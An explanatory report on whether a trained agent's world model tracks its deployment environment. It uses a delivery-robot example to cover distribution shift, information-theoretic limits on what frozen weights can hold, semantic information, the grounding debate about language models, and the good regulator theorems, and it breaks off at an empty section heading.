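# How closely a trained agent's world model tracks the environment it is deployed in

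## What an agent's world model is and what it means for it to track an environment

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that operate web browsers are all agents. An agent's *world model* is whatever in the agent lets it predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. The essay *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), from World Labs, a company that builds generative models of 3D scenes, traces the phrase to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality.

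Developers usually train an agent in one setting and use it in another, and even when the setting is the same, it may change between training and use. Any trained agent's world model may therefore differ from the environment the agent now works in. A robot whose map matches its building is useful, but that match doesn't guarantee that the map would still be accurate if somebody moved a wall.

### A delivery robot and a door

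*Delivery Robot Domain in the Situation Calculus* (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998) describes a small world, written for teaching, with a robot, a parcel, a key and a door that may be locked. In a similar world with travel times added, a robot carries parcels from the mail room to an office. The short route goes through a door and takes one minute, while the long route follows a corridor and takes three. If the robot tries the door and finds it locked, it has to turn back and take the corridor, for a total of four minutes. A caretaker locks the door on some evenings but not others, and the robot cannot see the lock from the mail room.

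The *state* of this environment is a complete description of it at one moment: where the robot and the parcel are, and whether the door is locked. An *action* is anything the robot can do, such as moving to the next room, pushing the door or putting the parcel down. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, write it as

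$$P_{ss'}(a) = P(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a).$$

Pushing an unlocked door takes the robot through with probability 1, and pushing a locked one leaves it where it is. The transition function also includes the caretaker's habits. Whatever the robot does in the evening, the door is locked the next morning with some probability $p$.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to its next action. It works from observations because part of the state may be hidden, as the lock is here. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the standard way to handle hidden facts, which is to keep a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states that the agent revises with each observation. In the mail room, a well-informed robot's belief state assigns probability $p$ to "locked". Once the robot pushes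 the door, that probability becomes 1 or 0.

One policy tries the door first, and another always goes round. Trying the door takes $(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot 4 = 1 + 3p$ minutes on average, so it beats the three-minute detour when $p$ is below 2/3. *Regret* is the shortfall of an agent's performance from the best achievable. At $p = 0.1$ the door-first policy averages 1.3 minutes and has no regret, at least compared with this one alternative. At $p = 0.9$ it averages 3.7 minutes, and its regret is 0.7 minutes. For goals that an agent either achieves or misses, Richens and colleagues use a relative version, the *failure rate* $\delta$. An agent with failure rate $\delta$ succeeds with at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best policy's probability of success. If the best policy gets 80 parcels in 100 to the office on time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 gets at least 72 there on time.

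Now suppose the robot trained under a caretaker with $p = 0.1$ and is then deployed under one with $p = 0.9$. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between training and deployment in how situations arise or develop. A shift can also occur without any change to the building, for example if a manager starts sending the robot out at night when it has only ever worked mornings. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, distinguish changes to the environment from changes to the objective, such as a new office on the delivery list. An agent that copes with the new office shows *task generalisation*, and one that copes with the new caretaker shows *domain generalisation*.

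### Three things that share a name

Some researchers use "world model" for an internal record of how things stand now. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network holds the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. Formally, let $\alpha$ be the camera, which turns the world into input; let $f_1$ be the part of the network that turns input into internal activity; and let $g$ be a simple function that reads something off that activity. The network contains a world model if

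$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

for some simple function $\varphi$ from the real world to a reduced picture of it. For the delivery robot, $\varphi$ might reduce the building to two facts, the room the robot is in and whether the door is locked. The equation then requires that $g$ can recover both facts from the network's activity. (When researchers train a small model to do the reading, they call it a *probe*.) The word "simple" matters a good deal here. With no limit on $g$ and $\varphi$, every network would satisfy the equation trivially.

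The robot needs more than a record of the present to predict what will happen when it pushes the door. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, in its section *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, lists "some model of the world" and "a model of the consequences of its actions" as separate requirements for an agent that reasons about what to do. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward through trial and error, "world model" refers only to a predictor of consequences. Richens and colleagues define a world model in this sense as any approximation $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ that differs from the true transition function by at most some bound $\epsilon$.

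The robot can plan with the predictor only if the predictor takes the action as an input. A model trained on security footage in which doors open for staff with key cards would predict that doors open when someone approaches. That prediction is correct for the footage but useless to a robot without a card. Zhu points out that, in general, predictors trained without actions average over whatever behaviour produced the data.

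A *causal model* also predicts the effects of changes that come from outside, which Richens and Everitt call interventions. Suppose a timer switches off the corridor lights at six, and the caretaker, when he locks up at all, does so at six. A dark corridor is then evidence of a locked door, and a predictor can use that association. Then the building manager replaces the timer with a motion sensor, and the corridor goes dark whenever it is empty. $P(\text{locked} \mid \text{dark})$ was high under the timer, but $P(\text{locked} \mid do(\text{dark}))$, the probability of a locked door when someone turns the lights off, is no higher than the overall rate. With a model that holds only the association, the robot takes needless detours when the empty corridor is dark at noon. A causal model represents the hour as affecting the lights and the caretaker separately, so it still predicts the lock correctly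 after the timer is replaced.

Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale of models proposed by Jacob Andreas, which runs roughly as follows. The lowest level is a lookup table of memorised answers. The next is a map of the solar system, followed by an orrery, whose moving parts show where the planets will be tomorrow. The highest is a gravitational simulator that can calculate how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

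Authors do not keep to these distinctions, and their definitions conflict. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the core task of a world model as predicting the next scene of a video. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) would restrict the term to systems that represent state, model transitions between states (including under intervention, where relevant) and generate testable predictions. World Labs counts planners, which output actions, as a kind of world model. Li and colleagues point out that, under their own definition, some networks that other researchers call world models do not necessarily contain one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its images look and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves task performance, so progress under one interpretation is not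 comparable with progress under another.

The rest of this report uses "world model" in the predictive sense. A representation of the present state is then one part of a world model, and a causal model is an especially demanding kind of world model. This usage is broad enough to include a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position from a table of move sequences, which Li and colleagues would not call a world model. The table is still a poor model of anything outside its entries.

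### Explicit and implicit models

An *explicit* world model is a separate component built to predict the environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, divided their agent into a large network that learns to predict the environment and a small controller that learns to act with its help. The component can also be a list of written rules, as in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), where each rule pairs a condition on a record with the change that follows. The agent adds, refines and retires rules as the system changes, while the parameters of the language model that edits them stay fixed.

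An *implicit* world model is predictive information inside a policy or network that nobody built as a predictor. Suppose the delivery robot runs on a single network that turns camera images directly into wheel commands, with no component that stores $p$. If the robot heads for the door on weekdays and takes the corridor on Sundays, its policy suits a building where $p$ is below 2/3 on weekdays and above it on Sundays, and an engineer could infer this by watching it. She could infer little else, because the Sunday detour fits $p = 0.7$ as well as $p = 0.99$ and might have nothing to do with locks, for instance if the trainers had penalised noise near a chapel. Richens and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable agents must carry information of this sort. Language models attract the most argument, since they train on text full of events and their consequences. Zhu thinks they may pick up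 implicit models this way, but warns that a system can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting the results of actions.

### Coupling and accuracy

*Accuracy* is how well a model's predictions fit a given environment, whatever the reason for the fit. *Coupling* is the degree to which the agent's model would be correspondingly different if the environment were different. The literature has no agreed technical definition of coupling, and this one is specific to this report. Other authors use the word loosely. *Agentic World Modeling*, for example, calls agents and world models "closely coupled" because each helps to improve the other.

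Suppose a robot uses a map that a surveyor drew last year and nobody has updated since. The map is accurate only as long as the building stays the same. If a builder had bricked up a doorway in the spring, the map would still show the doorway.

The locked door allows a more exact statement. Let $m(p)$ be the frequency of locked mornings that the robot's model would contain if the true frequency were $p$. The error in a given building is $|m(p) - p|$. Coupling is about how $m$ moves when $p$ does, and for two possible buildings with frequencies $p$ and $p'$ a simple measure is

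$$\frac{m(p') - m(p)}{p' - p},$$

which equals 1 if the model shifts exactly as far as the building and 0 if it does not shift at all. Four invented robots show how the two quantities come apart.

| Robot | $m(p)$ | Error at $p = 0.1$ | Error at $p = 0.9$ | Coupling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the old frequency | $0.1$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Keeps a perfect tally | $p$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor misses one locked door in five | $0.8p$ | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
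| Sensor wired backwards | $1 - p$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |

The frozen robot has a slightly better model than the robot with the poor sensor in the old building, but a far worse one in the new building. The words "in the matching way" are needed because of the robot with the backwards sensor, whose model responds fully to the building but in the wrong direction. Accuracy can be measured in a single building, but a coupling ratio can't, because it compares what the model would be in two.

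It also matters when the difference arises. If the builder had bricked up the doorway before the surveyor's visit, the map would have shown a wall. The map is therefore coupled to the building as it stood on the day of the survey, but not to any later state. Similarly, coupling that comes from training data, or from selection among trained systems, is complete before the agent starts work. We call this *mediated coupling*, and we use *direct coupling* for coupling that comes from what the agent observes while it runs.

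No agent's model tracks everything in its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that such an agent is smaller than its environment and so cannot store an accurate, fully detailed model of it. A claim about coupling therefore has to specify which features it concerns. The delivery robot's model, for example, needs to track the locks but not the colour of the walls.

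The most similar definition in the literature is a definition of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This counterfactual has the same form, but it is about the agent's policy instead of its model. Richens and Everitt describe agents similarly, but say that agents would change their behaviour if they *knew* that the consequences of their actions had changed. Coupling concerns whether a change in the world reaches the agent's model, which this added condition takes for granted.

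### Where the match can fail

One mismatch can arise between the training environment and the model. The robot may have seen too few mornings to estimate $p$, or never have gone near the west wing. It may also have learned to predict the lock from a substitute, such as the dark corridor, which is reliable as long as the timer stays in place. More training data from the same building would not expose the substitute, because it predicts the lock correctly there.

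The training and deployment environments can also differ, as when the new caretaker arrives. A model can describe the place where the robot trained perfectly and still be wrong about the place where it works. Roboticists regularly face this problem because they often train robots in simulation, which is cheaper and safer. Zhu and World Labs both describe the resulting *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how things behave in a simulator and in reality.

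Even an accurate world model may not lead to good actions. Li and colleagues describe a network whose internal activity has two parts, one of which contains a world model while the output depends only on the other. A delivery robot built like that could hold an up-to-date record of every lock in the building and still keep trying the locked door. In a milder case, which Zhu notes, a model may predict observations accurately but miss what matters for choosing an action. Zhu adds that a compact model that keeps only the relevant facts can support good decisions.

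Agents with equally good training records can perform differently once their environment changes. Three robots work in the old building, where $p = 0.1$. One has the frozen estimate, one keeps a tally, and one always takes the shortest route and has no information about locks. All three try the door first, average 1.3 minutes, and have no regret, so further timing in that building would not distinguish them. Under the new caretaker, the frozen robot and the shortest-route robot average 3.7 minutes indefinitely, while the tallying robot switches to the corridor once its estimate passes 2/3 and takes three minutes from then on.

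Good performance after a change is also weaker evidence of an accurate world model than it seems. If the new caretaker locks the door on half of all evenings, trying the door first takes 2.5 minutes on average and is still the better policy. The frozen robot is slower than before, but it has zero regret even though its estimate is wrong by 0.4.

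## Two routes from the environment to the model: training and live observation

A robot that counts locked mornings keeps collecting evidence after its training ends, unlike a robot with a frozen estimate. We can measure how much difference this makes with *mutual information*, a quantity from Claude Shannon's information theory. The mutual information between two quantities is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

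This applies to coupling as well. Suppose there are many buildings, each with its own robot, and an engineer reads one robot's model to estimate how often the door in its building is locked. If every robot has the same frozen estimate, she learns nothing from it, even where it happens to be right. If the robots keep perfect tallies, she can read off the answer. She can also get the answer from robots whose lock sensors are wired backwards, by inverting their estimates. Mutual information therefore measures how strongly a model varies with its environment, but not whether it varies in the matching way. Coupling requires some mutual information, but a model with plenty of it can still be wrong.

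### What frozen weights can hold

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. If training is the robot's only contact with the world and its weights stay fixed afterwards, anything they contain about the deployment building must have come through the training building. Training can lose some of the information that the training building provides about the deployment building, but it can't recover information that the training building lacks.

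The general result is the *data-processing inequality*. Let $D$ be the deployment environment, $T$ the training environment and $W$ the weights. Training may involve chance, such as random starting weights, provided the chance events have nothing to do with $D$. Then for anyone who already knows $T$, the weights add nothing about $D$, which in symbols is $I(D;W \mid T) = 0$. The information that $T$ and $W$ jointly carry about $D$ can be added up in either order:

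$$I(D;T) + I(D;W \mid T) = I(D;W) + I(D;T \mid W).$$

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative, so

$$I(D;W) \le I(D;T).$$

The limit is the same for every architecture, training algorithm and quantity of data, but it holds only if $T$ includes every channel through which the agent's makers got information from the deployment building. For example, if an engineer visits the building and adjusts the robot's reward to suit what she saw there, $T$ must include her visit.

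An agent's weights can hold information about an environment that never affected the agent. For example, two offices may have similar locks because the same firm fitted both, so a robot trained in the first office knows something about the second. But a locksmith may change the second office's locks after training, so the weights are informative about them only to the extent that such changes are rare or predictable.

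A deliberately simple, invented example gives the limit a size. Each building has one door, which is permanently open or permanently locked, and the two kinds of building are equally common. The robot trains in one building and works in another, where the door is in the same state with probability 0.9. Without any evidence, uncertainty about the deployment door is 1 bit. Someone who knows the state of the training door still has an uncertainty of

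$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the training door supplies 0.53 bits, and the weights carry at most that. A robot that learned the training door perfectly reaches the limit. If its training was sloppy and the weights are right about the training door only 95 per cent of the time, they are right about the deployment door 86 per cent of the time and carry about 0.42 bits. More training data could close that gap, but it couldn't take the robot past 0.53.

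### What a sensor adds

Now suppose the robot has a sensor that reads the deployment door correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The robot starts out 0.9 confident in the answer it learned in training, or odds of 9 to 1. A reading that contradicts this answer is four times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right (0.8 against 0.2), so each contrary reading divides the odds by four. The odds drop to 9 to 4 after one contrary reading and to 9 to 16 after two.

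The last column of the table gives the average delivery time if the trained answer was "open", so that the robot tries the door first. As before, the trip takes one minute through an open door, four if the robot has to turn back, and three by the corridor.

| Contrary readings | Belief in the trained answer | Minutes if it tries the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.92 |
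| 3 | 0.12 | 3.63 |

After two contrary readings, the robot estimates that the door is probably locked, but trying it is still slightly quicker than taking the corridor. Only the third reading changes which route the robot should take. An observer who watched only its route would miss the first two changes in its beliefs.

Averaged over all the readings the robot might get, including those that agree with its training, one reading raises its information about the door from 0.53 to 0.64 bits, and a second raises it to 0.72. The limit on frozen weights doesn't prevent this gain, because the robot stores the readings in memory and leaves its weights unchanged. Enough independent readings would bring the total arbitrarily close to 1 bit. If a bent bracket makes the sensor repeat the same error every time, however, the second reading adds no information and the robot's belief stays at 0.69.

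Live observation still relies partly on training, because the robot has to know that its sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, a figure it also learned before deployment. If fog in the new building makes the sensor no better than a coin toss, two contrary readings will still lower the robot's belief to 0.36, even though they carry no information about the door.

The calculation also assumes that the robot combines its evidence perfectly. Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, simulated small round agents that had to drive around a racetrack without touching the walls. Some agents had direct access to a model sampled from their own experience on the track, and these needed almost no involvement from their controllers. Others had to build an internal predictor while they drove. When the researchers cut the links between the two parts of these agents'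 controllers, so that the agents could no longer combine information there, few learned to drive well, and those that did combined it inside the predictor. These are toy agents with two-bit controllers, and experiments are needed to find out how well larger trained systems revise their models in use.

### Choosing among trained agents

Developers often train several agents, test them all and keep the best. If they run the tests in the deployment environment, their choice of agent carries information about that environment, even though no agent's weights change.

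The amount is easy to bound. Suppose there are $k$ candidates and the trials pick out number $J$. The weights that go into service depend on only two things, the set of candidates and the number $J$. The candidates together carry at most $I(D;T)$, by the argument above. The number $J$ can take $k$ values, and a choice among $k$ possibilities contains at most $\log_2 k$ bits. Hence

$$I(D;W_J) \le I(D;T) + \log_2 k.$$

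Choosing between two agents adds at most 1 bit of information, and choosing among a thousand adds at most about 10. Each doubling of the number of candidates raises the maximum by 1 bit.

Two candidate robots could be enough to learn whether a single door is locked. If one predicts that the door is open and the other that it is locked, a single trial shows which robot to keep and supplies the 0.47 bits missing from training. The trial can't help if both robots learned the same prediction in the same training building, so a developer who relies on selection needs candidates whose predictions differ on what training left uncertain.

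The limit is more severe in a larger building. With twenty independent doors, each like the one above, training leaves $20 \times 0.47 \approx 9.4$ bits unknown. Selection would need at least 667 candidates to supply them all, and more in practice, because 667 is enough only if the candidates differ in an ideal way and the trials are free of noise. A robot that walks round and tries every handle gets the same information in one afternoon.

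Repeated selection can add more information. If a developer varies the winner at random, tests $k$ variants and repeats this for $g$ rounds, the limit rises to $g\log_2 k$ bits on top of what training supplied. Natural selection also works in rounds, over very many generations, and in both cases the result is still mediated coupling.

### Information that makes a difference

Mutual information counts every correlation, including those with things that don't matter to the agent, such as the colour of the walls. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) call plain correlation "syntactic information" and define *semantic information* as the part of it that a system needs to maintain its own existence.

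Their test is to scramble the correlation between a system and its environment, leave everything else alone, and see what the system loses. One of their examples is a population of birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If each bird is moved to a randomly chosen environment, its memory is intact but no longer fits its surroundings, so more birds die over the following year. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster. Hurricanes moved to a different stretch of warm ocean and cool air are in much the same condition an hour later, because a hurricane depends on warm water but not on information about where that water is.

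Formally, let $x_0$ and $y_0$ be the states of the system and the environment at the start. Scrambling replaces their joint distribution $p(x_0,y_0)$ with the product $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$, which keeps the same mixture of birds and the same mixture of forests but removes any match between them. Both versions then run forward to a time $\tau$. The *value of information* is the difference in viability,

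$$\Delta V = V(\text{actual}) - V(\text{scrambled}).$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as negative entropy, roughly how narrow a range of states the system stays within. Organisms can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their atoms, so an organism whose state becomes too uncertain is probably dead. They admit that the measure is imperfect, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy and the measure would not detect one turning into the other. The value of information can be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

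Partial scrambling shows how much of the information matters. Suppose a system has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. The experimenter looks for the most destructive scrambling that leaves survival unchanged. That scrambling removes the 1,000 bits and keeps the bit about food, so 1 of the system's 1,001 bits is semantic information.

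The theory has a stored and an observed kind of semantic information. The stored kind comes from the match that exists at the start, like the bird's memory of its hiding places. The observed kind is what the system picks up as it goes along, as a bacterium does when it repeatedly senses which way the food lies. For the observed kind, Kolchinsky and Wolpert start from *transfer entropy*,

$$I(Y_t; X_{t+1} \mid X_t),$$

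the information that the system's next state carries about the environment's present state beyond what the system's present state already carried. To test it they leave the starting match alone and scramble the influence of the environment on the system at each step. If the clock starts at deployment, stored information is what mediated coupling supplies and observed information is what direct coupling supplies. If it starts later, some of what the agent learned on the job counts as stored.

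The same test works for delivery robots, with delivery time in place of survival. Suppose a fleet of robots like the one in the door example has no sensors, and its trained answers are right in nine buildings out of ten. Robots that expect an open door average 1.3 minutes and robots that expect a locked one take the corridor, so the fleet averages 2.15 minutes. Shuffling the robots among the buildings makes their answers right only half the time and raises the average to 2.75 minutes, so the trained information saves 0.6 minutes per delivery. A fleet that always tries the door averages 2.5 minutes before and after the shuffle, which shows that it doesn't use any information it may have about which building it is in. It is also faster than the shuffled fleet, so using information about the wrong building is worse here than using none.

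Kolchinsky and Wolpert would object that in this version a person sets the goal, so the information has meaning for that person and not for the robot. This objection is fair if the aim is a theory of meaning, but it matters less if the aim is to find out whether a robot uses its information about the building.

### Does history or present contact fix what a state represents?

Philosophers have a related dispute about what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. One answer is present causal contact, in the way that smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Fred Dretske gave a strict version of this idea in 1981, under which a signal carries the information that a door is locked only if the probability that it is locked, given the signal, is 1. A trained answer that is right nine times out of ten fails that standard, even though it carries 0.53 bits in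 Shannon's sense.

Causal contact alone doesn't easily explain error. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, usually flies and occasionally pellets. If its visual state represents whatever causes it, then the state represents a pellet when a pellet causes it, and the frog is never wrong. Ruth Millikan and others in the tradition of *teleosemantics* appeal to history instead. On their view, the state represents flies because the response survived by getting ancestral frogs fed when a fly was there, so snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Dretske later appealed to history too, proposing that an indicator becomes a representation when learning gives it control of behaviour because of what it indicates.

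Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject history as a basis for their own theory, since they want a measure that applies to any physical system whatever its origins. The disagreement is clearest in an imaginary case. Suppose a factory accident produces a fleet of robots with exactly the weights of a trained fleet, each in the matching building. The two fleets will behave identically from now on, and scrambling will cost them the same. On a strict historical account, only the trained fleet represents anything. (A third position is that of Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, for whom an observer attributes the model to the system.)

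Language models have made the dispute more pressing, because many of them have contact with the world only through text. In a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages and then starts to answer in their place. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, and most people feel that when it uses the word, it isn't really referring to coconuts.

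Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think this intuition is mistaken when applied to at least some language models. In the peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. It must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. For the causal condition they point out that people write text about a world they live in. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and they still manage to talk about it, because they learned of it from others. A language model is one more link in that chain of testimony. (The data-processing inequality applies to the chain too: a model trained only on text can know no more about uranium than the text reveals.)

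For the historical condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rank a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred kind. The rankings usually take truthfulness into account, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They therefore argue that this process selects the model's states for tracking facts, and that a false answer is a misrepresentation. They make a similar claim about *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, a model given a few colour words with their numerical codes can work out the codes for other colours. The model loses what it learned this way when the session ends.

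Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, replies that the history in question belongs to the raters. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, so its environment selects against the mistake directly. A language model gets a low ranking when a person dislikes its answer, so it is connected to the world only through that person. This is the best objection to the feedback argument, because raters make mistakes. Where they share a false belief, training favours the false answer, and it is hard to see how that could give a state the function of tracking the truth. The objection is less convincing against reference in general, since people also learn most of their words, and many false beliefs, from other people. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* goes further and suggests that language models recombine text written by people who have contact with the world,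 without needing any of their own. On that view, a model can still teach a reader something, as a dictionary can.

In a later blog post, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models differ substantially from biological systems because they depend completely on human mediation. They also describe two kinds of system that don't depend on raters in this way. Networks trained only to predict moves in a board game can come to track the position on the board, because that helps them predict moves. And developers now train some robot models on images, joint positions and actions together, so that training favours states that help the robot act successfully. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objected in a comment that engineers also tune the simplest feedback controllers to guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. The two conditions alone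 don't seem to give a clear answer.

Some critics accept that function matters but deny that it comes from training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes "deployment functions", which depend on what people design, deploy or use a system for. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. Its parts also have functions if they contribute to this, even if nobody knows how they work. Roman concrete resists seawater because of minerals that the Romans knew nothing about, and on this view those minerals still had a function. The main argument is the practical one that researchers who look inside networks usually want to explain how the networks perform at their present job. A drawback is that the same weights could represent different things in two offices that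 use them differently. Content would then depend again on people outside the system, which people in the grounding debate wanted to avoid.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that a model trained to predict the next word does not necessarily do only that. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what it does.

None of these positions changes how much a model can know about the place where it is used. Historical accounts exist largely to explain how a state can be about something and still be wrong about it. If a language model's training text ends a month before an election, the model may well be able to refer to the winner on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, but its weights contain only whatever evidence the earlier text held about who would win. A news report in its prompt can supply the result.

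## Theorems on whether a good controller must model what it controls

The data-processing inequality limits how much a robot's model can contain, but it doesn't show that the robot needs a model. In the old building, the shortest-route robot did perfectly well without any information about locks. Several theorems supposedly show that a controller can't perform well without a model. If they did, an engineer could infer from a controller's good performance that it has one.

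### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system that is in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, and a *regulator*, their word for a controller, that makes a response $r$. The state and the response together determine an outcome $z = \psi(r,s)$. In one of their examples, the regulator is a hunter's brain, the system is the gun and a passing pheasant, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

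A regulator is *optimal* in their sense if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

as small as possible, which means that the outcome is as predictable as possible. The proof describes the regulator by the probabilities $p(r \mid s)$ of its responses in each state, so it assumes that the regulator can respond to the state itself.

Suppose, then, that the delivery robot can see the lock from the mail room. The outcome is the delivery time in minutes.

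| Response | Door unlocked | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Try the door | 1 | 4 |
| Take the corridor | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the door is locked on one morning in ten. A robot that takes the corridor when the door is locked, and tosses a coin to choose between the door and the corridor when it is unlocked, has an outcome entropy of 0.99 bits. If the robot instead always uses the door when it is unlocked, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

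The proof generalises this step. If a regulator randomises, in some state, between responses that lead to different outcomes, then shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more likely overall lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between responses that lead to the same outcome. Replacing that randomness with a fixed choice leaves the outcome unchanged and gives the "simplest" optimal regulator, whose response is a function of the state, $r = h(s)$.

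Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because its responses come from applying the mapping $h$ to the system's states. *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a note on the result's relevance to reinforcement learning, treats the problem as a single decision, in which $h$ is the policy. In those terms, the theorem is that some optimal policy is deterministic. It doesn't cover every good regulator, despite the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, because they allow that others may do equally well while being "unnecessarily complex".

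The robot's table shows how little $h$ may contain. Only the policy of always taking the corridor brings the entropy to zero, so the optimal regulator responds the same way in both states. It counts as a model of the lock even though watching it would reveal nothing about the lock.

The optimal regulator is also slow, taking 3 minutes, while a robot that looks at the lock and picks the faster route averages 1.2. But the second robot's times vary, so it is worse by the entropy criterion. A reader of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post that extends the result, objected that this criterion doesn't specify where the outcomes should lie. The author replied that a narrow range of outcomes is often necessary for achieving a goal, though not sufficient. But a robot that only has to be quick on average doesn't need a narrow range.

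Conant and Ashby's one remark relevant to coupling is that if the frequencies $p(s)$ drift slowly, the mapping $h$ will change appropriately, so a changing system needs a changing model. But in the robot's case the corridor is optimal however often the caretaker locks the door, so $h$ never changes. Even when the best $h$ does change, the proof doesn't show that an actual regulator would change with it. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the brain must model its environment, which is far more than they had proved.

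### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, published a repaired version in 2021. He first drops the assumption that the regulator sees the state. It receives only an observation $x$, such as whether the caretaker's van is in the car park, and it maximises the average value of the outcome instead of minimising entropy. The best response then depends only on the *posterior*, the belief state that the observation justifies. Two observations with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to both the same way.

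This makes the response a function of the posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a matching result for entropy and stresses that theorems of this kind are about behaviour, not internal structure. The robot acts as if it had calculated a probability, but a list that pairs each observation with a route would produce the same behaviour.

Wentworth's second step does constrain what is inside the regulator. The regulator now sees $x$, stores a summary $m$, and loses access to $x$. It then receives a second input $y$, which determines its goal, and must choose its action using only $m$ and $y$.

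Suppose the robot looks at the car park in the morning, and what it sees implies a probability $q$ that the door is locked. Later it learns which office the next parcel is for. The offices differ in how long the corridor route takes, which we can call $c$ minutes. A locked door still costs the robot a minute before it takes the corridor, so trying the door takes $1 + qc$ minutes on average. It beats the corridor when

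$$q < 1 - \frac{1}{c}.$$

For the usual three-minute corridor, this gives the familiar threshold of 2/3.

| Corridor routes the robot may face | Thresholds for $q$ | What the summary must preserve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.67 | Whether $q$ is above or below 0.67 |
| 2, 3 or 10 minutes | 0.50, 0.67, 0.90 | Which of four ranges contains $q$ |
| Any length above 1 minute | Every value between 0 and 1 | $q$ itself |

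In the last row, a robot that stored the same summary for $q = 0.70$ and $q = 0.72$ would make the wrong choice on one of those mornings whenever the corridor took 3.45 minutes.

The general proof has the same form. Wentworth assumes that for any two different posteriors there is some $y$ under which the best response differs. An optimal regulator must then store different summaries for different posteriors. He also assumes that the summary contains no more information than necessary, so observations with the same posterior share a summary. Summaries therefore correspond one to one with posteriors, so $m$ encodes the posterior.

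The result depends on the assumption that a variety of goals may arrive after the regulator has compressed its observations. A tight memory limit alone wouldn't be enough, since a robot with a single destination needs to store only one bit. The limit does rule out a robot that keeps a photograph of the car park and calculates nothing until the parcel arrives. Such a robot retains all the information in the posterior without having calculated it.

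Optimality is a strong assumption too. The robot that confuses 0.70 with 0.72 loses about two seconds on the 3.45-minute route, so a robot that is merely very good could have a blurred model. (Theorems about agents given many goals rely on a similar variety, but allow for imperfect agents.)

Training a neural network has roughly this structure, with the training data as $x$, the weights as $m$ and each later input as $y$. On this reading, the theorem concerns mediated coupling, although real networks are neither optimal nor as compact as possible. The theorem also describes a regulator that already suits one particular relation between observations and states. If the caretaker starts coming to work by bicycle, an empty car park no longer means what it did, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the robot would change its interpretation.

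### The internal model principle

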